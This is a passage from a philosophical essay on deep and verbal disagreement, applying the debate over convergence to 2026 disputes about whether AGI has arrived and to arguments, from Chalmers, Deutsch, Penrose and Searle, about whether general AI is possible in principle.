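Henry can resist in two ways. He can decline to play because a choice made in ignorance of what God has revealed leaves out the most important fact. Or he can play, accept the result, and say that it concerns only which methods people should use together. He could then agree that schools and courts should rely on geology and still believe that the Earth is 6,000 years old, because a practical reason for adopting a method is not evidence that its results are true. The game might bring people with opposed worldviews to agree on public rules, which is often what a legislature needs, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement about the age of the Earth.

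### Suspending judgement

In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, Feldman questions what Fogelin counts as a resolution. Two people resolve a disagreement if one rationally adopts the other's view, but Feldman says they also resolve it if both rationally suspend judgement. In the second case they have not settled the issue, but they no longer have different beliefs about it.

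Feldman reads Fogelin as claiming that framework propositions are special, in that people cannot argue about them as they do about anything else. Henderson reports that Feldman considers and rejects three explanations of this: the parties might have private evidence that they cannot communicate, the same evidence might allow more than one reasonable response, or framework propositions might lie beyond rational assessment. Feldman answers that even if they did, someone who saw that she had no argument for her own framework over her opponent's ought to suspend judgement, and so ought her opponent.

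Henderson thinks Feldman's definition makes resolution too easy. She borrows a model from the philosopher Isaac Levi, in which one person is certain that a claim is true and another is certain that it is false. To begin a joint inquiry, both give up their certainty. All they then agree on about the claim is that it is either true or false, which they could have agreed on without meeting. By Feldman's definition, they have resolved their disagreement before either has offered an argument. Fogelin wanted to know whether argument can bring people closer on matters like abortion, which requires them to end up agreeing on something substantial. Feldman does say that suspending judgment can be progress, because people learn that their earlier view depended on a principle with little support. Henderson grants this, but people who must act together usually need more than that.

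In practice, the parties might not suspend judgement. Melchior argues that Feldman shows only what they ought to do by objective standards of rationality. If Henry believes that scripture outweighs the fossils, then by his own standards the evidence is not evenly balanced and he has no reason to suspend judgement. He may be wrong about this, but telling him so only repeats the disagreement.

Feldman counts an able opponent's dissent as a reason for doubt, much as Janice's answer was for Danny. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about the quality of one's evidence or reasoning. How strongly it counts depends on how reliable the other person is, and in a deep disagreement each side will tend to judge that by the principles in dispute. Richard can hardly treat Henry as a good judge of the Earth's age without giving some credit to Henry's method. Ranalli finds the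 same split between conciliatory and steadfast views on deep disagreement as on ordinary disagreement between peers. He counts Feldman and Jonathan Matheson as conciliatory, and Klemens Kappel, who has written about higher-order evidence in deep disagreement, as steadfast. On either view, discovering a disagreement may move people a little, but they would converge only if each gave the other's judgement about as much weight as their own.

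Matheson also asks whether a basic principle can be supported by its own standards. He imagines a person who trusts a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. The person asks the ball whether it deserves trust and gets the answer "It is decidedly so", so the principle of trusting the ball passes its own test. The principle of trusting observation can pass a similar test, since people mostly observe that their observations hold up. This kind of support therefore cannot decide between the two principles.

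It is more informative when a principle fails its own test than when it passes. If the ball is asked whether to trust it and answers "Don't count on it", its follower has a reason to stop trusting it from a source he accepts. An opponent who finds a conflict like this in someone's principles needs to share only a little logic with them, so this is one of the few kinds of reason that could change someone's mind in a deep disagreement. But most widely held principles don't fail so obviously, and their defenders have had a long time to repair them.

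According to Melchior, Matheson holds that both parties to a deep disagreement should believe whatever the true epistemic principles dictate. Each therefore has a sufficient reason to do so, even if one of them sincerely thinks those principles are false. Melchior does not dispute this, but he points out that such a reason may not persuade a thoughtful and honest person at all, because people can only identify the true principles by using the ones they already have.

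### "At the end of reasons comes persuasion"

Fogelin took his pessimism from Wittgenstein, who wrote in *On Certainty*: "At the end of reasons comes persuasion." The remark follows a passage about people who consult an oracle where others would consult a physicist, and Wittgenstein then asks the reader to think of what happens when missionaries make converts. A pessimist will take this to mean that once reasons run out, people have only rhetoric, pressure and charm.

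Turner and Wright are pessimists about argument, but they reject Fogelin's assumption that argument is the only rational way to change one's mind. A palaeobiologist may argue from the chemistry of RNA, mutation rates and the fossil record that all living things share an ancestor from two or three billion years ago. A layperson who accepts this after hearing a few facts is mostly trusting the scientist. To judge the argument himself, he would need a course of study, which would teach him a great deal that nobody could put to him as premises. People who read, train and "simply knock about in the world" come to understand many things at once, and Turner and Wright see nothing irrational in that.

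They do not extend this to every way people come to agree. On an unruly jury, they write, good reasons get mixed up with cajoling, eloquence, social pressure and veiled threats, which may influence the verdict as much as the evidence does. Education also requires someone who accepts being taught. The layperson goes to the palaeobiologist because he already thinks she knows more than he does. Henry and Richard don't think that of each other, so they would disagree about which of them needed teaching.

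Godden and Brenner go further and argue that persuasion itself can be rational. They compare a concept to a unit of measurement, and a judgement to a measurement made with it. People who disagree about the length of a table can measure it again, but measuring cannot settle which unit to use. They take deep disagreements to be over concepts, where reasons instead work by showing how a new way of using a concept would fit with the rest of what people do.

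Godden and Brenner's clearest example comes from the childhood of the philosopher John Wisdom, who thought that three multiplied by zero should be three, because multiplying something by nothing leaves it alone. His tutor, instead of insisting, pointed out that three multiplied by three is three threes, three multiplied by two is two threes, and three multiplied by one is one three, so three multiplied by zero should be no threes. Wisdom gave way. He could now see how zero fitted into the arithmetic he was learning, though no fact had refuted him. Godden and Brenner imagine the Pythagoreans treating the square root of two in a similar way, by considering how similar it was to the numbers they already had. They say someone who refuses to extend the concept of number might be rigid or unimaginative without being mistaken.

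This last admission limits what their reply can establish. Matheson thinks a sufficient reason exists, though it may persuade nobody. Godden and Brenner describe considerations that do properly persuade people, but that a person may reject without error. So they can explain how two sides come to agree, but they cannot say that either side was obliged to. Wisdom was also a child who wanted to learn arithmetic from a teacher he trusted, and opponents in a public controversy seldom trust each other or want to learn from each other in this way. Godden and Brenner concede that Wittgenstein failed to persuade most philosophers to adopt his way of doing philosophy.

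It is also hard to say where this kind of persuasion ends and mere influence begins. Godden and Brenner exclude bribery, conditioning and sophistry, but suggest that some missionary preaching may qualify as rational because it appeals to the hearer's conscience and leaves the hearer to respond. Critics will find that too generous. A workable test, which Wisdom would easily pass, might be whether the convert could learn exactly how the persuader had proceeded and still endorse the change.

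### What to expect from a particular dispute

Nobody can tell at the outset that a dispute is beyond argument. David Adams, whom Godden and Brenner discuss, observes that the only way to find out whether ordinary argument will work is to try it until its resources are exhausted. He concludes that the parties should treat even an apparently deep disagreement as a normal one. Campolo's warning about false confidence justifies some caution, but Adams gives the better advice for most disputes, because wrongly judging a disagreement to be deep ends an argument that might have succeeded.

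Two people will probably converge if they both accept even one method that can overrule the sources they disagree about. Melchior imagines a creationist who trusts one geological technique above his reading of the Bible, and two other people who both trust a religious leader trained in geology. In both cases the dispute about the age of the Earth ends quickly, and Melchior concludes that it was never deep. This is a reason to look for such a method before giving up on a stubborn dispute. One way to find it is to ask each side to name in advance an observation that would count against its view.

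If no such method turns up, a sound argument aimed directly at the disputed commitment will seldom succeed, and its failure does not show that the argument is bad or the opponent stupid. Views are more likely to change slowly, through education, experience, the discovery of an inconsistency in one's own principles, or a comparison that makes an unfamiliar use of a concept seem natural. Phillips compares a belief under challenge to a loose tooth, which may need weeks of wiggling before it comes out. The result of a single debate is therefore weak evidence about whether reasons can work. When the two sides do come together, they will more often agree to suspend judgement or adopt common rules than agree on the answer.

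Ines might do better to ask Walter about his dog than to tell him again that behaviour is the only evidence of understanding, which is unlikely to persuade him. Walter is sure that the dog understands him when he says it is time for a walk, although it is much less like him than his granddaughter is. If he thinks about why, he may put less weight on likeness and more on what a creature does. Or he may decide that what matters is being alive, as the dog and the girl are and the machine on the dairy farm is not, and Ines may begin to see why he thinks so.

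## Disputes over what counts as general intelligence

Ines and Walter ended one of their quarrels over whether general AI had arrived when they noticed that each used the term for something different. The public quarrel may also come partly from different uses of the term. Asking each side for its definition may not reveal this, because people are often bad at defining the words they use, and two people can recite the same definition but apply it to different things. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a method that does not rely on definitions.

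### Banning the disputed word

Chalmers begins with a puzzle from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the tree is always between them. The puzzle is whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. People who agree on both points can only be disagreeing about what "go round" means. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means, and partly verbal when they also disagree about something else.

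His method has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed term, along with its undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. As a rough test, if reasonable parties came to agree on this sentence, whether they accepted or rejected it, they would agree on the original one too.
3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that. If there is none, the dispute was verbal.

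The third step has an exception. Two people may agree about everything a mouse does and everything in its brain but still disagree about whether it is conscious. Once they have banned "conscious", "experience" and similar words, they can no longer state their disagreement, but that doesn't show they have none. Chalmers calls such disputes bedrock and thinks they are rare. By contrast, if two people agree about every other feature of a vehicle, whether it is a "car" is a question about the word.

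He also insists that no sentence is verbal in itself. One pair of philosophers arguing about free will may disagree only about words, while another pair may disagree about moral responsibility. So the method has to be applied separately to each pair of opponents.

### The case that general AI is here

In their *Nature* comment of February 2026, Chen and colleagues refine a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They require enough breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, and enough depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They say any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they use clear cases to show what counts as enough. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it, however good it is at sums. Their standard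 is the individual human, so a system doesn't need to be superhuman. They also don't require it to work as a brain does.

People judge one another's intelligence by conversation, behaviour and success at solving problems, not by looking inside each other's heads. Chen and colleagues would apply the same standard to machines. Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, since general ability would account for a long run of varied successes better than a collection of separate tricks would. No single test is decisive, so they sort the evidence into tiers, which Johnson describes. The lowest is ordinary conversation, where another group at their university found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real humans. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The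 highest is revolutionary discovery, which few humans manage. They hold that the best models had already reached the first two tiers.

They also answer several objections. Models assert falsehoods, but people have false memories and biases. Models have no bodies, but people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Models set themselves no goals, but neither did the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Models need far more data than a child, but a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who reached the same level in a year.

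These answers vary in strength. The chess example shows that slow learning need not produce a weaker player, but not that the slow learner would cope with an unfamiliar game, which is what many critics doubt. On embodiment, Daniel Story objected in a comment on Daily Nous that the definition had shifted. Chen and his co-authors began with nearly all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then said that requiring tasks that involve movement showed a bias towards humans. A radio alien might well be intelligent without meeting their original definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects to a second shift in the *Nature* comment, from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

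### Two replies

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and his co-authors of redefining the term. They say it originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. They consider high scores on well-known tests poor evidence of that competence, because developers can train a system on the questions or on very similar material. In one medical study they cite, models still answered accurately when key information was missing, but their answers became unstable after minor changes to the questions.

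They add that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons that had learned to pick out photographs with people in them could do so with new photographs, and nobody concluded that they could reason abstractly. Quattrociocchi and other colleagues also asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts. This is a good finding, but it doesn't separate mechanism from behaviour as cleanly as Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest, because an observer can see misplaced confidence and Chen could count it among the evidence.

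Some of their other evidence is out of date. The studies they cite on how few workplace tasks AI can reliably perform are from 2023. They also played down the mathematical results of early 2026 as recombinations of known techniques on isolated and sometimes obscure problems. But in September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution, generated by an internal model, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

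In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the way Chen and his co-authors compare people and language models, which treats both as black boxes and judges them by their outputs. Vannacci says that only the human mind is a black box, because engineers designed language models to predict the next piece of text. In Vannacci's view, this known mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to suppose that they are intelligent. Vannacci allows that general AI is possible in principle, but would want evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

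This standard is too strict. The behaviour of any machine people could build, however able, would have some mechanical explanation. If neuroscientists one day explained human thought completely, the same standard would seem to make people unintelligent. Vannacci can reply that people count as intelligent whatever explains their thought, because the concept of intelligence comes from them, but then the argument rests on the meaning of the word. Knowing how engineers trained a model also probably doesn't amount to knowing how it produces an answer. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that they "do not understand why we were successful".

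The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more modest version of the point on Daily Nous. He argued that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but she should look more closely if she knows that people have put great effort into making imitations. Similarly, anyone judging what a system's human-sounding text shows should consider that engineers built the system to produce such text. This argument doesn't require a full understanding of language models. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, adds that it is circular to build a system to pass certain tests and then evaluate it with the same tests.

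### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed it had reached AGI, but that users could decide for themselves whether Astra qualified. Three days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said without qualification that AGI had arrived. He had made a similar announcement in March, Kahn reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026), and TechSpot notes that he had then pointed to the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. That interest doesn't make Huang's claim false, but he didn't say what he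 meant by it. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", a remark quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester also criticised Marcus over definitions, because he had helped to write one definition of AGI and then switched to the harder list of tasks in a bet of his.

Accounts differ over whether Brockman had a definition in mind. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds none in his statement or in Huang's. The Next Web reports that he used the one in OpenAI's charter, which it paraphrases as systems generally smarter than humans. The charter's definition is highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive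 capabilities, and that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. If Brockman meant the charter's definition, he and Walsh could both be right, because a system might do most paid work better than people and still fail at something every child finds easy.

The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. These include:

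- Turing's imitation game;
- the Lovelace Test, in which a system must originate something that its designers cannot account for through its design, which is close to what Vannacci asks for;
- Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures how many ordinary human jobs a program can do acceptably;
- the coffee test of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home.

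The society found evidence of several proposed components of general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested Astra on others. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting one system with what several have done. Astra formalised and verified the Navier–Stokes proof, but the stronger internal model found it. Overall, the society found that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

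Tests for general intelligence can disagree about the same systems. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He compared the claim with five families of definition. Definitions based on task performance supported it, while those based on levels of capability, human intelligence testing, or efficiency in learning new skills did not. Definitions based on economic output were inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing workers. The exercise is only a demonstration, because Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and some of the evidence is already out of date. The verdict on learning efficiency relied partly on puzzle scores from 2025, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports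 far higher scores on a newer set. Still, the exercise shows that people can accept all the same results and reach either answer, depending on the definition they choose.

### The dispute without the word

Suppose that Chen and Marcus may not use "AGI", "general intelligence" or "intelligent". Judging by what they and their co-authors have written, they could both accept the following:

- Language models do well on demanding tests in many fields, and their output is often indistinguishable from a person's.
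- They sometimes state falsehoods with confidence.
- They needed far more data than a child does.
- They generally act when a user gives them a task, and do not form lasting goals of their own.
- They produce their answers in a different way from people.

The last four are usually raised as objections to the claim that general AI has arrived, but Chen and colleagues concede all four and deny only that they matter. Replying that a system without its own goals "isn't AGI" is therefore arguing about the word, unless the critic can name something else the system will fail to do because it has no goals.

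Some disagreements remain even without the banned words. The clearest is an empirical one about how well the models' skills carry over to new situations. Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect a model that does well on a test to do worse in real settings that differ only modestly from it. Chen and his co-authors credit the models with flexible competence, so they should expect a much smaller decline. The sentence "these models do nearly as well on unfamiliar work as on the tests" contains none of the banned words, and it comes close to passing the test in the second step. If both sides accepted it, Marcus would lose his main objection, and if both rejected it, Chen would lose the claim to flexibility.

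Whether the inner mechanism matters is harder to classify, because it could matter in two ways. It can matter as evidence. If a model gets medical questions right by a shortcut, we should expect it to fail when the shortcut stops working, and this is again a question about new situations. But some critics think mechanism would matter even if the behaviour were faultless. Maudlin imagines an enormous look-up table with a suitable reply to everything anyone could type. He says that no one would call it intelligent, although its answers would be as good as a person's. With "intelligent" banned, he might say that the table doesn't understand anything, as the philosopher John Searle said of computer programs. If "understand" is banned too, he may have no other words for what the table lacks. Then either the dispute was verbal after all or it is about something too basic to put in other words,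 and banning words can't show which.

Vannacci's dispute with Chen therefore differs from Marcus's. A model that handled every new situation well would largely answer Marcus, whose main complaint is brittleness, but it would not change Vannacci's view at all if the model's known mechanism still explained its success.

Applying the method to Huang's announcement means removing "AGI", which leaves only his congratulations to OpenAI on a strong model and the number of chips it took to train.

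The remaining dispute is over which abilities count as general intelligence. Joscha Bach, an early researcher in the field, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google counts even the first large language models as general, though barely articulate, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. The two could agree on every fact about what the models can do and how much text they needed for training, because they differ over which of these facts matters more.

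### Is the term essentially contested?

The philosopher Gallie (1956) discussed disputes of this last kind in *Essentially Contested Concepts*. He imagined a game like skittles with a championship but no points and no judges. One team plays for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters call it the champions because they sincerely think it plays best. Gallie thought that "art", "democracy" and "social justice" work in a similar way. People argue endlessly about the proper use of these terms and give respectable reasons for their views, but no argument can settle the matter.

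He set out five conditions for such a concept. It must credit someone or something with a valued achievement. That achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity, and it must be open to unpredictable change. Each side must also know that others use the concept differently, and must use its own version against theirs. He saw that a confusion between two meanings could meet all five conditions, so he added two more. The rival users must acknowledge a common exemplar, such as a great skittles team of the past from which every current team learned. It must also be plausible that their competition sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement.

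Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that every definition of AGI involves a judgement about what is worth having. For example, OpenAI's charter defines AGI by work that people pay for, while Wozniak's test requires a machine that can act in a kitchen. They also criticise a Google DeepMind framework for leaving out physical tasks, because they think it values mental abilities over physical ones. They may read too much into some of these choices. Someone who studies reasoning may leave out physical tasks without thinking less of physical skill, and researchers with different purposes can use different terms.

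The sixth condition is more doubtful, and Aguilera Briones, who finds a partial fit with Gallie's account, leaves it open. Chen and his co-authors take humans as their clear case and present today's systems as the machines Turing envisioned. Marcus and his co-authors appeal instead to the researchers who brought the term into use in the 2000s. One of those researchers, Ben Goertzel, made "artificial general intelligence" a book title after a colleague suggested it, and he told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Like Gallie's teams, each side claims loyalty to the original idea, but they trace that idea to different sources. On the seventh condition, competition over the term has probably produced better tests, but it has also given companies a reason to announce that they have passed them.

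So the fit is only partial, and much of the dispute is not endless in Gallie's sense. He contrasted contested concepts with scientific theories, most of which eventually suffer a "knock-out" under methods that all sides accept. Claims about how well skills transfer can be refuted in the same way. A technical term only a few decades old should also be easier to split or abandon than "democracy", if people wanted to.

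### Why people fight over the word

People who disagree about what counts as general intelligence mostly don't want to settle the matter by letting each side keep its own definition. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes that people cannot knowingly talk past one another. A German speaker who denies that seven billion people are alive, because he thinks "billion" means a million million, will give way once someone explains the English word. But Marcus and his co-authors already know that Chen uses "AGI" differently, and they object to that use.

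*Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) discusses a case from the philosopher R. M. Hare. A missionary meets cannibals who also use "good" as a general term of praise, but apply it to quite different people and actions. Even if the two sides mean different things by the word, they still disagree, because each is recommending a different way to live. In a later paper, *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Sundell and Plunkett call disputes like this metalinguistic negotiations, in which the speakers are really arguing about how to use a word or which concept to employ.

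The outcome of this negotiation has practical consequences. Chalmers points out that a verbal dispute is not merely verbal when a law or contract uses the word, or when the word has strong associations, as "torture" does. "AGI" meets both conditions. Aguilera Briones notes that some contractual rights depend on whether AGI has arrived, and that the verdict can affect company valuations and hasten or delay regulation. Salvaggio worries that the public will take the label to mean that a system knows what it is talking about, and trust it with decisions that need judgement. Two people who agree about everything a model can do could therefore have good reasons to disagree over whether to call it AGI. Those reasons would concern the effects of using the word, and others could examine them as they would any other argument.

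Lawmakers can avoid much of this dispute by leaving "AGI" out of the statute and naming the abilities that concern them, such as finding security flaws without human help. People who say that general AI is impossible cannot avoid it so easily. By Chen's standard, their claim is already false unless they can name an ability on his list that today's models lack. By Vannacci's standard, no list of abilities could refute them, but they would have to explain why a known mechanism rules out intelligence in a machine.

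## The argument that general AI is possible in principle

The usual case for the possibility of general AI starts from human beings, who show that general intelligence can exist. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. The human brain and body produce that intelligence.
3. Brains and bodies are physical systems.
4. Some artefact could do whatever such a system does that matters for intelligence.
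5. So general AI is possible in principle.

The conclusion follows from the four premises and depends mostly on the one about artefacts. That premise is easier to accept than it looks. A laboratory that assembled a living brain cell by cell would have made an artefact, and many people who dismiss the idea of thinking computers would grant that such a brain could think. John Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that a program could be a mind, grants this.

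The argument therefore shows at most that some artefact could have general intelligence. To show that a digital computer could have it, the argument needs two premises in place of the one about artefacts. The first is that a computer could simulate the brain and body closely enough to match what they do, and the second is that a computer that did so would be generally intelligent. To show that people could build such a thing, the argument also needs the premise that they could learn enough about the brain, or find another route to intelligence, with the time and resources they will have.

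### Chalmers and Deutsch

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives two versions of the argument which conclude that general AI is possible in practice as well as in principle. According to his emulation argument, the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it before long, and emulating it would produce AI of at least human level. By a machine he means a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, as the other organs of the body seem to be. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries, and Chalmers allows that a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban might stop people from using this ability.

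Chalmers's evolutionary argument, which doesn't depend on copying the brain, is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He notes that one could resist this by claiming that evolution had supernatural help, needed a history too complex to repeat, or needed enormous luck. Luck is hard to rule out, because creatures who can ask the question will find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, however rarely it does so elsewhere. But a need for luck would mean that intelligence is hard to produce, which threatens the claim that people will build general AI more than the claim that general AI is possible.

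In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, the physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argued that general AI "must be possible" because computation is universal. He said that a general-purpose computer with the right program and enough time and memory could emulate anything that physical objects do, in as much detail as anyone wanted. Brains are physical objects, so some program could do what brains do. This argument doesn't depend on how brains work. Deutsch nevertheless thought that the field had made no progress in six decades, and he blamed bad philosophy.

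The principle behind his argument comes from an earlier paper. *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) proposed that a universal computing machine working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. If classical physics were true, Alan Turing's universal machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, could not do this, because a classical object can be in any of a continuum of states and there are too few finite inputs to represent them all. Deutsch described a universal quantum computer that is compatible with the principle. It does some tasks much faster than Turing's machine but computes only functions that Turing's machine can also compute, so an ordinary computer could imitate it given an enormous amount of time.

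*David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes an essay in which Deutsch says that the principle of universality was a guess until he "proved it" in the 1980s. He was more careful in his 1985 paper, where he compared the principle to the conservation of energy, which no experiment could refute directly but which physicists would abandon if a well-tested theory contradicted it. Deutsch showed that the principle fits quantum theory as physicists know it. Whether it holds throughout nature is an empirical question, and physicists still have no agreed theory of quantum gravity.

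### The modest and bold theses

Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, warn that many writers confuse principles like Deutsch's with the original Church–Turing thesis. Alonzo Church and Turing held that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can compute by following a definite procedure, such as long division with pencil and paper. The evidence for this is strong. Several mathematicians tried to define such procedures precisely, and their different definitions all covered the same functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains. But the thesis doesn't cover whatever else a brain may do.

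Copeland and Shagrir distinguish it from two claims about physics:

- **The modest thesis:** a Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system computes.
- **The bold thesis:** a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy.

The modest thesis isn't enough to show that computers can be intelligent. It implies that if the brain is a computer, a Turing machine can compute whatever the brain computes, but it doesn't imply that the brain is a computer. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, criticizes philosophers who overlook this gap. Even Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, moves too quickly when he says that a computer can obviously simulate the brain because, by Church's thesis, it can simulate anything that can be described precisely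 enough as a set of steps. Church's thesis doesn't establish that the brain can be described this way.

So the argument for digital computers needs the bold thesis to hold only for brains and bodies, and only to the accuracy that intelligence requires. This protects the argument from some of the standard objections to the thesis. Suppose someone checks a radioactive sample every second and writes 1 if an atom has decayed and 0 if none has. If decay is truly random and the record goes on forever, almost certainly no program could produce it, because there are far more endless strings of digits than programs. If brains contain this sort of randomness, a simulated brain would make different random choices from the original. But choosing coffee when it could as easily have chosen tea would not make it less intelligent.

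Small errors matter little for the same reason. Copeland and Shagrir discuss an idealized particle that bounces between mirrors inside a square, where any error in its position doubles with every round. Predicting its position after twenty rounds to within half the square's width would require knowing its starting point to within about a two-millionth of the square's width. If brains are anything like this, a simulation of a particular woman would soon drift away from what she actually did. But general AI only requires that the simulation go on behaving like an intelligent person, just as a weather model may get next month's rain wrong and still produce believable weather.

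Piccinini also objects that the bold thesis applies to every physical system alike, so it can't explain what is special about minds. This is a problem for people who think computation explains thought, but not for the possibility argument, since an engineer can simulate a storm without believing the storm computes anything.

Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody yet knows whether either thesis about physics is true. Even if both were false, that would not refute the argument that some artefact could be intelligent. If brains rely on a process that no Turing machine can simulate, builders could try to use the same process. Chalmers gives this reply to critics who say that thought is not computation.

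### Who denies which premise

Hardly anyone denies that humans have general intelligence, since the definition of general AI uses humans as the standard. Some researchers doubt that "intelligence" names a single thing, but Chalmers shows that we can discuss particular capacities instead, such as the ability to write programs, so this dispute is largely about terminology.

Dualists hold that the mind is not physical, and many religious thinkers attribute thought to a soul. Both groups can reject the premise that the brain and body produce human intelligence, though dualists don't have to. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he accepts the argument because he sees little evidence that anything non-physical affects the brain in a way nobody could emulate. A dualist who rejects the argument must say that something does. That is a strong claim, because it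 requires some neurons to fire when physical causes alone would not make them. Neuroscientists could look for such events, so part of this dispute is empirical. If a believer would keep believing in the soul whatever neuroscientists found, because they hold that revelation outranks observation on this subject, the rest of the dispute is a framework disagreement.

People who agree that the brain produces intelligence seldom deny that the brain is a physical system. They disagree about what an artefact could reproduce. In Edge's *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose says that something in conscious understanding "simply isn't computational", but that it belongs to physics we do not yet know. Penrose (1990) thought that a process no computer could properly simulate would probably be found in an important gap in present physics. He can therefore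 deny that a digital computer could match the brain and still allow that some other artefact could.

Penrose supports his view with a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, and that part of the dispute is formal. His claim about physics is empirical, and Deutsch's 1985 paper describes how a claim of this type could fail a test. Suppose a theory implied that a device could determine, within a fixed time, whether any program would eventually stop. No Turing machine can do this for all programs. But an ordinary computer could run the programs, and if one stopped after the device had indicated that it never would, the theory would be false.

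Penrose's position depends on a discovery in fundamental physics and on neurons exploiting what physicists discover. The most realistic design that Copeland and Shagrir describe for a machine more powerful than a Turing machine involves a huge, slowly rotating black hole. Piccinini sees little reason to believe that neurons have access to such exotic resources.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also denied that a computing machine could emulate human thought, because he did not think the brain works by manipulating symbols according to rules. Chalmers answers that an artificial system need not work that way either, and could instead use networks of simple connected units. Today's language models are networks of this general type.

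Searle accepts that a computer could simulate a brain, as it can simulate the weather. But he denies that simulating a mind is enough to have one, for reasons to do with the biology of brains. He also complains that people who think the brain is a computer treat dualism as the only alternative. He is right that there are others, because one can accept that the brain is wholly physical and still reject the step from simulation to intelligence.

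Whether Searle rejects the argument depends on what "intelligence" means. For the purposes of his argument, Chalmers measures intelligence by what a system does, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who is sceptical that AI is conscious, calls present systems "arguably already intelligent" in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. Like Ines's neighbour Walter, Searle could accept general AI in this sense, but if intelligence includes understanding, he and Chalmers have a framework disagreement. Searle has to allow that a machine might do everything a person does without understanding any of it, so his objection offers little comfort to someone who fears losing her job to a machine.

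According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), relatively few philosophers are committed to theories that completely rule out conscious AI. Many sceptics accept that general AI is possible in principle and deny only that people could build it. Van Rooij and colleagues take this position, and Landgrebe and Smith do so for brain simulation in their 2026 paper. These disputes are formal where they depend on a proof that some task is intractable, and empirical where they depend on what people can find out. A sceptic who accepts the principle but says people will never build general AI has to identify an obstacle that would stop every method people might try, including methods nobody has thought of.

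### Why repeating the argument fails

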